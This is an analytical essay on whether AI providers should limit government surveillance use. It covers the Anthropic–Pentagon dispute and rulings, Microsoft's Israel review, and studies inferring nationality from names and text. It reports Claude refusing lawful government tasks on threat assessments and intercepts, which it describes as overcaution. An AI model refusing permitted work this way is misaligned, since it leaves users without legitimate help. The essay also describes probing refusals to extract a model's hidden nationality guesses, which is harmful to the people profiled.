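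Microsoft discovered the use only after the Guardian's article in August 2025 prompted a new review. In May, it had announced that internal and external reviews found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company's privacy commitments to customers prevented it from accessing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* adds that, according to Microsoft, nobody had told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, what kind of data the unit planned to store.

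The same commitments limited the review. Smith wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. The reviewers worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Leaked documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data there, not all of it necessarily from Unit 8200. Such business records can show that a customer keeps an enormous amount of data, but not that the data consists of phone calls. Microsoft therefore enforced a rule about conduct without looking at the conduct itself, about three years after that conduct reportedly began.

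An AI model might do better than a storage service here. The unit reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate calls as well as to store them, and a model can't translate a call without processing what the callers said. But translating a single call looks like ordinary work, and if the calls arrive one at a time, the model's input may not show that there are millions of them.

Microsoft's decision probably did not end the surveillance. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, that the decision would not harm the military's operational capabilities, although the official had an obvious reason to say so. Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military controlled. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the country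 where Microsoft stored it, and that Unit 8200 had planned to move it to Amazon's cloud.

In May 2026, EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its inquiry. Microsoft closed the inquiry in June, stating that its "factual findings remain the same", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. It promised to review national security contracts more thoroughly before signing them, and to change how it oversees employees who hold foreign governments' security clearances. The change in oversight probably responds to a real problem, since the Israeli newspaper Globes had reported that headquarters was investigating whether the Israeli subsidiary had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

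### The complaint that "surveillance" is vague

Anthropic's dispute over its own rule also became public in September 2025. In the Semafor article *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, Albergotti (2025) reported that the company had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. Two senior officials told him that Anthropic would not make an exception for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. They caused problems for some contractors because, according to the officials, Claude models were in some cases the only top-tier models cleared for top secret work.

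The officials worried that Anthropic was using vague terms so that it could interpret its rules broadly, and that it enforced them selectively based on politics. Semafor noted that the policy did not specifically define "domestic surveillance" in law enforcement. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes a clause from the policy that did not use that term and forbade users to "target or track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". The word "domestic" may have come from how Anthropic applied the policy to government customers. An unnamed source told Gizmodo that agencies used Claude for national security work, while the policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance.

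The officials had a stronger case that the clause was too broad. Suspects rarely consent, so on a literal reading it would stop a detective from using Claude to map one suspect's phone under a valid warrant. OpenAI's policy at the time banned only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to allow legal monitoring by the police. An older Anthropic policy had listed "any law enforcement application" among its prohibited uses, with exceptions. Anthropic reworded this part of its policy in September 2025 and, in its *Usage Policy Update*, described the new language as clearer, with no change in what it allowed.

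The current text decides the detective's case against him, because its examples of forbidden tracking include "monitoring in law enforcement investigations". He may disagree with that rule, but it is hardly vague. Anthropic made it more specific by listing kinds of data and use, which required no information about the suspect. A nationality-limited rule needs the same work, because it also has to define surveillance.

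### Legitimate foreign intelligence

The detective's warrant raises the main objection to conduct-based rules. If the rules apply whoever the target is, an American agency can't use the model to trace militants in Syria. The agency would probably turn to a company with fewer limits, and Americans might then lose their protection too.

Supporters can answer by allowing exceptions that depend on suspicion of a particular person and on a legal process that records it. An exception might read, "You may follow a single device if an order from a court or an authorised senior official identifies it and states why its user is under suspicion." Applying it doesn't require anyone to establish the user's nationality. The model can prompt for the order's reference number, much as it could prompt for a record of location checks, and an inspector can later ask the agency for the order.

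Existing law has similar exceptions. The AI Act lets police use live face recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or a suspect in certain serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. A French suspect and a Brazilian one are in the same position. In the United States, FISA has since 1978 generally required a judge to find probable cause that the target of a national security wiretap inside the country is a foreign power or its agent. (Nationality does come back in through the definitions, because the statute defines "agent of a foreign power" more broadly for people who are not US persons.)

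These exceptions suit cases where the agency has already found a suspect, but much intelligence work starts earlier. An analyst who wants to know who visits the abandoned cement factory in Syria can't name a device in an order, because the search is meant to find one. The table compares the rules on four requests, and the exception in its last column is the one for a single device under an order.

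| Request | Nationality-limited rule | Conduct-based rule | Conduct-based rule with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the phones at the factory each hour | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Follow one phone from the factory that an order identifies | Allowed if the owner is foreign | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Identify everyone who visited the factory | Allowed for the foreigners | Forbidden | Forbidden |
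| Group the phones in an Ohio file by owner | Forbidden for the Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The prohibition's main drawback is that it would block the factory search, and it is hard to know from outside how often agencies need searches like that. Section 702 collection, a large part of American foreign intelligence, already starts from particular accounts, such as an email address that an agency links to a foreigner abroad, although no judge approves each choice. Work of that kind could probably fit the exception if the agency recorded its reasons, but buying a whole region's phone records could not.

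A drafter could widen the exception to cover places. An order might then permit a search of one building for one month if most visitors are probably fighters. This would allow the factory search, but it would also cover the American soldiers and any local workers who passed through, and the agency could later ask to search a larger building or a whole district. American law generally requires no individual order for surveillance of foreigners abroad, so the agency would also have to create the approval process itself. The DIA created one for its database of US locations, but no AI company can make it do the same for Syria.

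## The case for leaving the limits to law and the government user

The Pentagon holds that no AI company should set such conditions. It wants its contracts to include an "all lawful uses" term, which would let the military use a model for anything the law permits and leave government officials and their lawyers to decide what that includes.

The argument is that if a model can't establish people's nationality, it can't establish whether a request to analyze their data is lawful either. Whether the analyst may lawfully group his million phone records by owner depends on who the owners are, where they were, how the agency got the data and who approved the search. With its records and lawyers, the agency can judge this better than the model can, and its officials have a legal duty to follow the law. A model that refuses because of a guess about nationality overrides people who know more than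 it does.

A wrong refusal can also cost lives. Suppose officers are evacuating Americans from Beirut and ask a model to work out from phone locations which of two thousand people are still in the city. This counts as bulk tracking of Americans. An officer would see at once that the ban wasn't meant for this case, but a model trained on the ban might refuse, and the officers would only find out during the evacuation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September ruling against Anthropic, on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models" that shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail.

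Supporters also appeal to democracy, since voters can remove a president whose surveillance they dislike but not Anthropic's chief executive. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks, as quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor of mission-critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses, as he explains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026).

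The White House has since acted on part of this concern. A presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that warfighters depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. As described, the memo covers changes to a model already in use but would not cover a refusal that the provider trained in before delivery.

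### How the talks broke down

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions, and the company agreed to drop all but its two red lines. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from December to early March. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

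Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. A military official would understandably dislike this. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

The other incident concerned a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor on Claude's use in the operation, and Michael took the comment as questioning whether that use was proper. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds that press reports Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Before the Department acted against the company, Amodei confirmed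 that Anthropic did not object to the use.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would ever hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

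The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon kept using Claude during the transition. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that the models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This can support either side, since the restrictions evidently did not make Claude useless in a war, but the more the military relied on it, the more harm an unexpected refusal could do.

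### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had used two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

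Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and a supplier enforcing its contract terms did not fit that description. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor rather than buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

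On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The first pages of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) list Katsas as the majority's author and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson as the dissenter, although a Bloomberg Law account quoted by PJ Media names Henderson as the majority's author. Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas. The statute behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive. Henderson read the statute more narrowly. Constantin reports her view that its history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

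| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive needed? | In effect, yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result for the designation | Struck down | Upheld |

The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision, because the statutes differ. That difference explains why the courts disagreed about what a supply chain risk is, but not why they reached opposite findings on retaliation, which concerned largely the same events.

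Neither court had to decide who should set the limits on surveillance. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". His ruling lets the Secretary treat a refusal trained into a model as a supply problem for the military, but that refusal could still protect Americans from surveillance.

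Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a risk, so a settlement did not seem close.

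In that interview, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development. RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic has permitted, along with foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two accounts conflict unless Michael meant autonomous weapons specifically.

### What Claude refused

Some evidence supports the Pentagon's fear of unexpected refusals. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appellate record, Claude refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Stanciuc also reports the court's observation that Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once.

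As described, none of these refusals turned on a target's nationality. They look more like ordinary overcaution, in which a model that has learned to avoid helping with violence declines to summarise an intercept because the people in it discuss an attack. Anthropic developed Claude Gov partly to handle more of this work. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company said that to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. That claim is compatible with the refusals in the record if they came from Claude's general safety training. (Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts, though, so the best of its knowledge may not have been very good.)

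An "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented such refusals by itself. Somebody would have had to retrain the model, and a competitor's model might have refused to process the same intercepts. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies to every supplier, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms.

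The Department can reduce the risk by testing. Before it approves a new Claude model, it and the cloud companies run prompts that imitate real work, which should reveal a model that won't read intercepts. Testing would help less if a provider had trained a nationality-limited rule into the model. The model's refusals would depend on its guess about the targets' nationality, which a few words in the prompt could change. It might therefore read intercepts in a test on phones in Baghdad but refuse during the evacuation from Beirut.

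The Pentagon is probably right on this point. Training a model to enforce a rule it can't apply will make it refuse some requests that nobody wanted refused and allow many that the rule forbids. But this argument is only about where to enforce the limit. Anthropic's limit on surveillance was only a contract term, which can't make a model stop in the middle of an operation. It gives the company grounds to complain afterwards, if the company learns of the violation.

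### Data the government can buy

Since a model can't judge for itself whether a use is lawful, "all lawful uses" means in practice that the model does what the agency asks and the agency is responsible for the result. That protects Americans only if the law forbids the harm and someone checks that the agency obeys the law.

Purchased data does not meet the first of these conditions. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's historical location records from a phone company. The DIA told Senator Wyden in its 2021 memo that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for data it buys. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* reports that there are few federal limits on what agencies may do with commercially available data, so letting the Pentagon use AI for anything legal would give it sweeping discretion.

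Suppose the analyst knows all 330 phones belong to families in Ohio and tells the model so. If the agency bought the records and followed its own procedures, the request may still be lawful, and under the Pentagon's term the model should help. The argument that the agency knows more than the provider doesn't apply here, because nobody is missing information about nationality. The two sides disagree about whether the government should be allowed to use the records this way at all.

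The Pentagon's supporters can reply that Congress should close the gap. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of records about Americans that otherwise require a court order. The Senate did not pass the bill before that Congress ended, so it lapsed. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well intentioned, was a good choice to write the rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thought it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but blamed some of the distrust behind the dispute on the lack of clear, current rules.

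Unlike a company's red line, legislation binds the agency whichever model it buys, which is a large advantage. Constantin cites the Pentagon's chief technology officer as saying that, by September 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. One supplier's limit protects people in Ohio only until the agency finds another supplier. But if the company defers to Congress, they have no protection from either the company or the law until Congress acts. A company that thinks the law is out of date can reasonably refuse to help in the meantime, and even Thayer allows it to decline the business.

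The second condition, that somebody checks, is also doubtful for purchased data. A special court reviews the government's procedures for Section 702 surveillance, but no judge has to approve a purchase from a broker. The phones' owners don't know their data is included, so they are unlikely to sue. Only the agency's own lawyers and inspectors are left to check, along with congressional committees if they ask. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reporting might help with malfunctions, but a supplier that can't see the prompts would have little to report about surveillance.

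A new statute would not remove the problem of nationality. If Congress barred agencies from buying Americans' location records, someone would still have to determine which records were Americans', and the broker's file has no column for nationality. Congress could ban the purchase of bulk location data about anyone, which would be a rule based on conduct. Otherwise, the protection would depend on how accurately agencies determine nationality.

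## Whether nationality can be inferred from the data in a request

A file without a nationality column can still contain many clues to nationality, such as people's names, the language they write in and where their phones are at night. If an AI model could reliably judge each person's nationality from those clues, it could apply a nationality-limited rule without the agency's records. Language models are good at using scraps of data to guess where people live, where they grew up and which language they learned first, but a person's citizenship can differ from all three.

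### What each signal measures

A name is a poor guide to nationality because it reflects the parents' choice and usually something of the family's history. The engineer from Pune shares her surname with people whose families have been American for two generations, and a woman who marries may take a surname from a country she has never visited. Language is no better, since many countries can share one and people keep speaking it after they move. Spanish, for example, is an official language in about twenty countries, and tens of millions of people in the United States speak it at home.

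A phone number's prefix shows which numbering plan the number belongs to. The prefix +1 covers the United States, Canada and much of the Caribbean. People often keep their number after they move. A teacher who moves from Ohio to Lisbon, for example, might keep hers for years because her bank sends codes to it. An IP address, the numerical address a device uses on the internet, roughly indicates where the connection enters the network, but a virtual private network can make a user in Toledo appear to be in Zurich. Mobile carriers also often route a roaming traveller's data through the home country, so a German tourist in Columbus may appear to be in Germany.

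The analyst's file contains only movements. A month of nights at one address is good evidence of residence, and a long trip to Pune every winter suggests family there. A visit to a US immigration office is weak evidence of foreign status, since applicants bring spouses and lawyers who may be citizens, and some visitors come to take the oath of citizenship.

Self-description comes closest to establishing nationality, because a person may write "I became a citizen last spring", but few people are that explicit. "As an American" might come from a citizen, a green-card holder or someone who grew up in Ohio without legal status, and people abroad sometimes run accounts that pose as American voters. Place of birth, when a text reveals it, is also strong evidence because the United States has long treated nearly everyone born on its soil as a citizen, but it can't identify citizens who were naturalised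 or born abroad to American parents.

### Guessing nationality from names

Researchers were classifying names by nationality well before language models could. Ye, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings*, used 57 million contact lists to build a classifier called NamePrism. People tend to correspond with others of similar background, so names that often appear in the same lists probably share an origin. NamePrism sorts names into 39 groups. On 13 common classes it had an F1 score of 0.795, against 0.580 for its closest competitor. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a group or wrongly adds people to it. The score depended heavily on whose names the researchers tested. *The Secret Lives of Names?* (2019) reports a NamePrism score of 0.795 on names from email and Twitter but 0.651 on names from Wikipedia.

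Language models do much better than older methods on the Wikipedia names. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini chose among 99 nationalities for 7,534 names. It was right 77.6% of the time when prompted to check its first answer, compared with 48.1% for the best conventional classifier. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) raised accuracy to 81.7% by having the model recall famous people with the same or a similar name and take a vote among their nationalities.

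The second method probably works less well on ordinary people. People with Wikipedia articles are fairly prominent, so the model may simply remember them. When asked directly about "Natalie Cook", GPT-4.1-mini answered American. The recall method gave the correct answer, Australian, and a well-known Australian beach volleyball player has that name. Most of the phone owners in Ohio are not famous, so the method can only find namesakes for them. In Inoshita's test, namesakes seem to have led the model to label an Algerian as French and a Ghanaian as German.

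Scores are lower for academics. *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026) tested GPT-5 on the names of about 4,000 authors of research papers, with up to 50 from each of 99 countries. GPT-5 picked the right country 58.6% of the time. Merging the countries into 39 groups raised accuracy to 75.3%, and merging them into 12 raised it to 79.1%, which suggests that many of the errors were between neighbours such as Russia and Ukraine. Newer models may do better.

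These scores also don't measure citizenship. Ming and colleagues took each author's country from the address of the author's institution and dropped authors who listed several countries. If the engineer from Pune published from a laboratory in Columbus, the correct answer for her would be the United States. The Wikipedia data treats "English" and "British" as different nationalities, as it does "Tamil" and "Indian". The three most common errors in Inoshita's simplest test were calling English people British, Tamils Indian and Welsh people British. These made up nearly a tenth of all the errors, and many of them may have correctly identified the person's citizenship.

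A rule that protects Americans only has to separate them from everyone else, so confusing Belarusians with Ukrainians would do no harm. Labelling foreigners as American would matter more, and GPT-4.1-mini did this to 24 Jamaicans and 22 Australians. It also mistook a Kenyan with a Sikh name for an Indian. Americans are among the hardest people to identify by name because their names come from all over the world. Inoshita notes that his study treats the link between names and nationalities as fixed, although migration, naturalisation and international marriage keep changing it.

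### Guessing origin from text

Language models can often infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on comments from 520 Reddit profiles, asking for eight attributes that included location and place of birth but not citizenship. The best model's first guess was correct about 85% of the time. GPT-4 placed one writer in Melbourne because they mentioned a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there. However, only 50 of the study's 1,184 labels concerned place of birth, and the researchers had made the labels themselves by reading the profiles.

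A good guess about someone's location may not reveal their citizenship. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) takes a short post that mentions an "Industrial Area", the price of snacks and karak, a spiced tea, and reasonably infers that the writer is in Qatar. But most people who live in Qatar are foreign workers and their families, so a model that called the writer a Qatari citizen would probably be wrong.

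*GraphProfiler* (2026), another study of inference from personal texts, uses a prompt that lists current residence separately from birthplace or hometown. The prompt's guidance on attributes doesn't cover citizenship. The prompt also instructs the model to answer "Unknown" when the texts don't support an inference. A model that followed this instruction on the analyst's file would answer "Unknown" for most owners, and the rule would then need a presumption about the nationality of all of them.

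First language is easier to infer than location or birthplace when the writer is working in a second language. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, gave Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, a sentence saying that an English learner with a certain first language had written the text that followed. They then measured how probable the model found each piece of the essay, and repeated this for every candidate language. For an essay with pieces $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and an opening sentence $c_\ell$ that names language $\ell$, the score is

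$$S(\ell) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c_\ell, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and the method picks the language with the highest score. It got 96.0% of 900 exam essays right with nine languages to choose from. The researchers had masked place names, personal names and nationalities first, so the model couldn't just read off the answer. It also managed 84.1% on transcripts of speech, with six languages.

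All of the writers were learners of English, so the study doesn't test whether the method can distinguish an American who grew up with English from an immigrant. A writer from Mexico City and a Spanish-speaking US citizen from El Paso could both leave traces of Spanish in their English. Those traces can also persist after a person becomes a citizen.

AI writing tools can remove traces of a writer's native language. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), from the same group, tested whether GPT-4o could identify the first language behind 450 essays. It was right for 88.9% of the originals. Accuracy fell to 64.9% after a language model corrected the grammar and to 28.7% after one paraphrased the essays. GPT-4o then often guessed Spanish, while Qwen3.6-Plus most often guessed Chinese. An agency that used these guesses could therefore select a different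 group of people from the same texts if it switched models.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, found that traces of a writer's first language have gradually become weaker in published research. They trained a classifier to sort abstracts into eight groups, including American and British English. Its accuracy was 72.8% on abstracts published up to 2015 and 63.3% on those from 2023 to 2025, although most of the drop came before 2023. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the oldest abstracts, the classifier recognised only 11% of the British ones, down from 56%, and recognised more of the American ones than before. If other foreigners' English changes in the same way, a model may flag more of them as American.

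The table shows how far each study's correct answers are from citizenship.

| Study | Test material | Choices | Accuracy | What the correct answer recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoshita, self-checking | 7,534 Wikipedia names | 99 | 77.6% | A label such as Kenyan, Welsh or Tamil |
| Inoshita, recalling namesakes | Names, with the same kinds of label | 99 | 81.7% | The same kinds of label |
| Ming and colleagues, GPT-5 | About 4,000 academics' names | 99 | 58.6% | Country of the author's institution |
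| Uluslu and colleagues | 900 learners' essays | 9 | 96.0% | First language |
| Utami and Sasano | Abstracts from 2023–2025 | 8 | 63.3% | Language of a country guessed from name and institution |

### A limit that better models do not remove

Suppose the engineer has a colleague who is also from Pune and came on the same kind of visa, but who now has a green card. They live in the same part of Columbus, work in the same office and fly to Pune every winter. Under FISA, he is a US person but she isn't. She will become one on the day she gets her green card, but nothing in the phone file will change.

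If people leave identical data, a classifier that sees only that data has no way to separate them. Let $q$ be the share of such people who are protected. If the classifier calls all of them protected, it is wrong about a share $1-q$. If it calls all of them unprotected, it is wrong about a share $q$. It could also pick at random, calling each person protected with probability $r$, but its expected error would then be

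$$r(1-q) + (1-r)q,$$

which always lies between $q$ and $1-q$. The lowest possible error is therefore the smaller of the two. If 60% of the people with the engineer's pattern of movements are protected, any classifier will be wrong about at least 40% of them. A better model can learn which answer is the less bad one, but it can't get below that floor.

A real file contains many such patterns, each with its own $q$, and the floor for the whole file is the average of the floors for each pattern, weighted by the number of people who show it. Richer data can lower the floor. For example, a government register or an email about a visa renewal would distinguish the engineer from her colleague. The limit therefore comes from the data, and it is severe for a file that contains only location points.

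Making the fewest mistakes may also be the wrong aim. If failing to identify a protected person is nine times as bad as wrongly flagging someone as protected, the model should treat everyone with a given pattern as protected whenever $q$ is above 10%. This is a presumption rule, and somebody has to choose the ratio of nine to one because better inference can't determine it.

### The errors in a file of a million people

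In this illustrative example, a file covers 1,000,000 people, 5% of whom are protected. A classifier detects 95% of the protected people and falsely flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged as protected | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Unprotected | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 95,000 | 905,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier misses 2,500 of the 50,000 protected people and wrongly flags 47,500 others, so half of its flags are wrong. It is right about 95% of the people in the file, but so would be a program that called everybody foreign and missed all 50,000 protected people. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a rule protects anyone.

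This result assumes a very good classifier, and no study in the table shows that anyone could build one for US persons. With such a classifier, an agency that deleted every flagged record would spare 19 out of 20 protected people and lose only 5% of the foreigners it was allowed to study. A supporter of the nationality-limited rule could fairly call that a success, though whether missing 2,500 protected people is acceptable is a political question.

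The share of wrong flags depends on what proportion of the people in the file are protected. If only 1% were protected, the same classifier would miss 500 of them and wrongly flag 49,500 other people, so 84% of all flags would be wrong. If half were protected, only 5% of flags would be wrong. A provider that tested its classifier on a balanced sample and then let an agency use it on foreign data could therefore badly overestimate how often its flags are correct.

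### Who the classifier misses

The 2,500 missed people would probably be concentrated in certain parts of the protected group. A classifier that relies on names, languages and trips abroad will work best on citizens who fit the pattern it uses to identify Americans. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5,000 of the 50,000 protected people are naturalised citizens, and that the classifier detects 59% of them and 99% of the other protected people. It would miss 2,050 naturalised citizens and 450 others, for the same total of 2,500. Naturalised citizens would then make up 10% of the protected people but 82% of those missed.

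The research data could introduce this kind of error. Utami and Sasano labelled a paper only when a model's guess at the authors' origins from their names matched the country of their institutions. They acknowledge that this excludes people with non-Anglo names from the native English groups, and that it can't account for a researcher with a Chinese name who grew up in the United States. If a provider trained its classifier on such data, an American named Chen would be likely to lose the protection that an American named Miller kept.

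Inferring nationality is also a form of profiling. To decide whom the rule protects, the model has to guess everyone's origins from their name, language, travel and family ties. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, treats inferring location or ethnicity from ordinary conversation as a privacy threat in its own right. An agency could also keep the guesses, which the model made to comply with a privacy rule, and use them for immigration enforcement.

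The provider could forbid the model to write that column, but the model's refusals would still reveal its guesses about nationality. An analyst could request the same routine analysis of each person in the file separately and record which requests the model refused. The provider might notice thousands of near-identical requests in an ordinary commercial deployment, but probably not on a classified network.

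### Files that reveal their population

The best objection to this argument is that a rule doesn't have to sort individuals. Suppose an agency uploads Ohio's driving-licence file, with photographs, and asks a model to match the faces to pictures from a protest. The model can identify the file from its licence numbers and county names. Most people in it are citizens or permanent residents, so the model can refuse the whole job without determining any individual's status. If 95% of them are protected, treating everyone as protected is wrong for only 5%. The minimum error rate, the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, is low whenever nearly everyone in a group has the same status.

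The data in a request can also indicate that someone isn't a US person. If a request names a serving colonel in the Russian army and asks for a summary of his published speeches, his position is strong evidence that he isn't one. A few foreign officials may also be US citizens, but a rule that blocked requests about all of them for that reason would be too broad to be useful.

Even the analyst's file of phone locations may be enough to infer the nationality of most of the phones' owners. If most of the points are in Columbus, the owners are mostly people who live in Ohio, and the model can refuse. If most of the points are in Frankfurt, the owners are presumably mostly German. Sorting by location misclassifies individual travellers and expatriates, but it works reasonably well for a whole city.

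An unreliable classifier can also be useful for describing a group. Ming and colleagues' model predicted China as the country for "Y. Wang" with about 55% confidence, close to the 56.5% of authors with that name whose institutions were in China. They consider this appropriate for analysing populations, but for one particular Y. Wang the prediction is little better than a coin toss.

The same thing happens with the illustrative million people. The classifier flags 9.5% of the file. If nobody in it were protected, the classifier would still flag 5%, and if everybody were, it would flag 95%. The protected share is therefore

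$$\frac{0.095 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.05.$$

So even if half of a classifier's flags are wrong, they can still be used to estimate the share of protected people correctly, provided that the classifier's error rates are known for this kind of population. When few people are protected, a small mistake in the assumed rates can greatly distort the estimate. If the true share is 1% and the classifier falsely flags 6% of foreigners instead of the assumed 5%, the estimate is about 2.1%, more than double the true share.

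A rule for whole datasets also has to specify how many protected people a dataset may contain. Forbidding any file that contains even one would rule out nearly every large file, probably including the Frankfurt phone data. If 1% of a population is protected, a random group of 100 people has about a 37% chance of containing no protected person ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and a group of 500 has about a 0.7% chance.

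A threshold avoids this, but it leaves protected people without protection when they are a small minority in the file. A rule that let the agency process a Portuguese phone company's records because nearly all the customers were foreign would not protect the teacher in Lisbon. A low percentage can also be a large number of people. A file of all the prayer app's users could pass a 1% threshold with more than 900,000 Americans in it.

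Border cities, international airports and American bases in Germany have mixed populations, so the model would again have to determine each person's nationality. Some files don't reveal which population they cover. A list of a million scrambled email addresses has no coordinates or county names, so the model would have to rely on the analyst to say where it came from.

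## How well intelligence and immigration agencies determine nationality

An intelligence agency trying to determine someone's nationality usually starts with an account and a reason to be interested in the person who uses it. It can also consult travel records, informants and other agencies, and it rarely has to work from a list of scrambled email addresses. An AI provider has much less information, so if the agencies make mistakes, a provider would probably make more.

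The US National Security Agency (NSA) has the most detailed public record of determining nationality, because of its surveillance under Section 702 of FISA, which has technically lapsed. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported that Congress postponed the date to 30 April. Congress later postponed it again, to June. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reported that the House rejected a further extension by 218 votes to 198, and that the law lapsed a day later, on 12 June.

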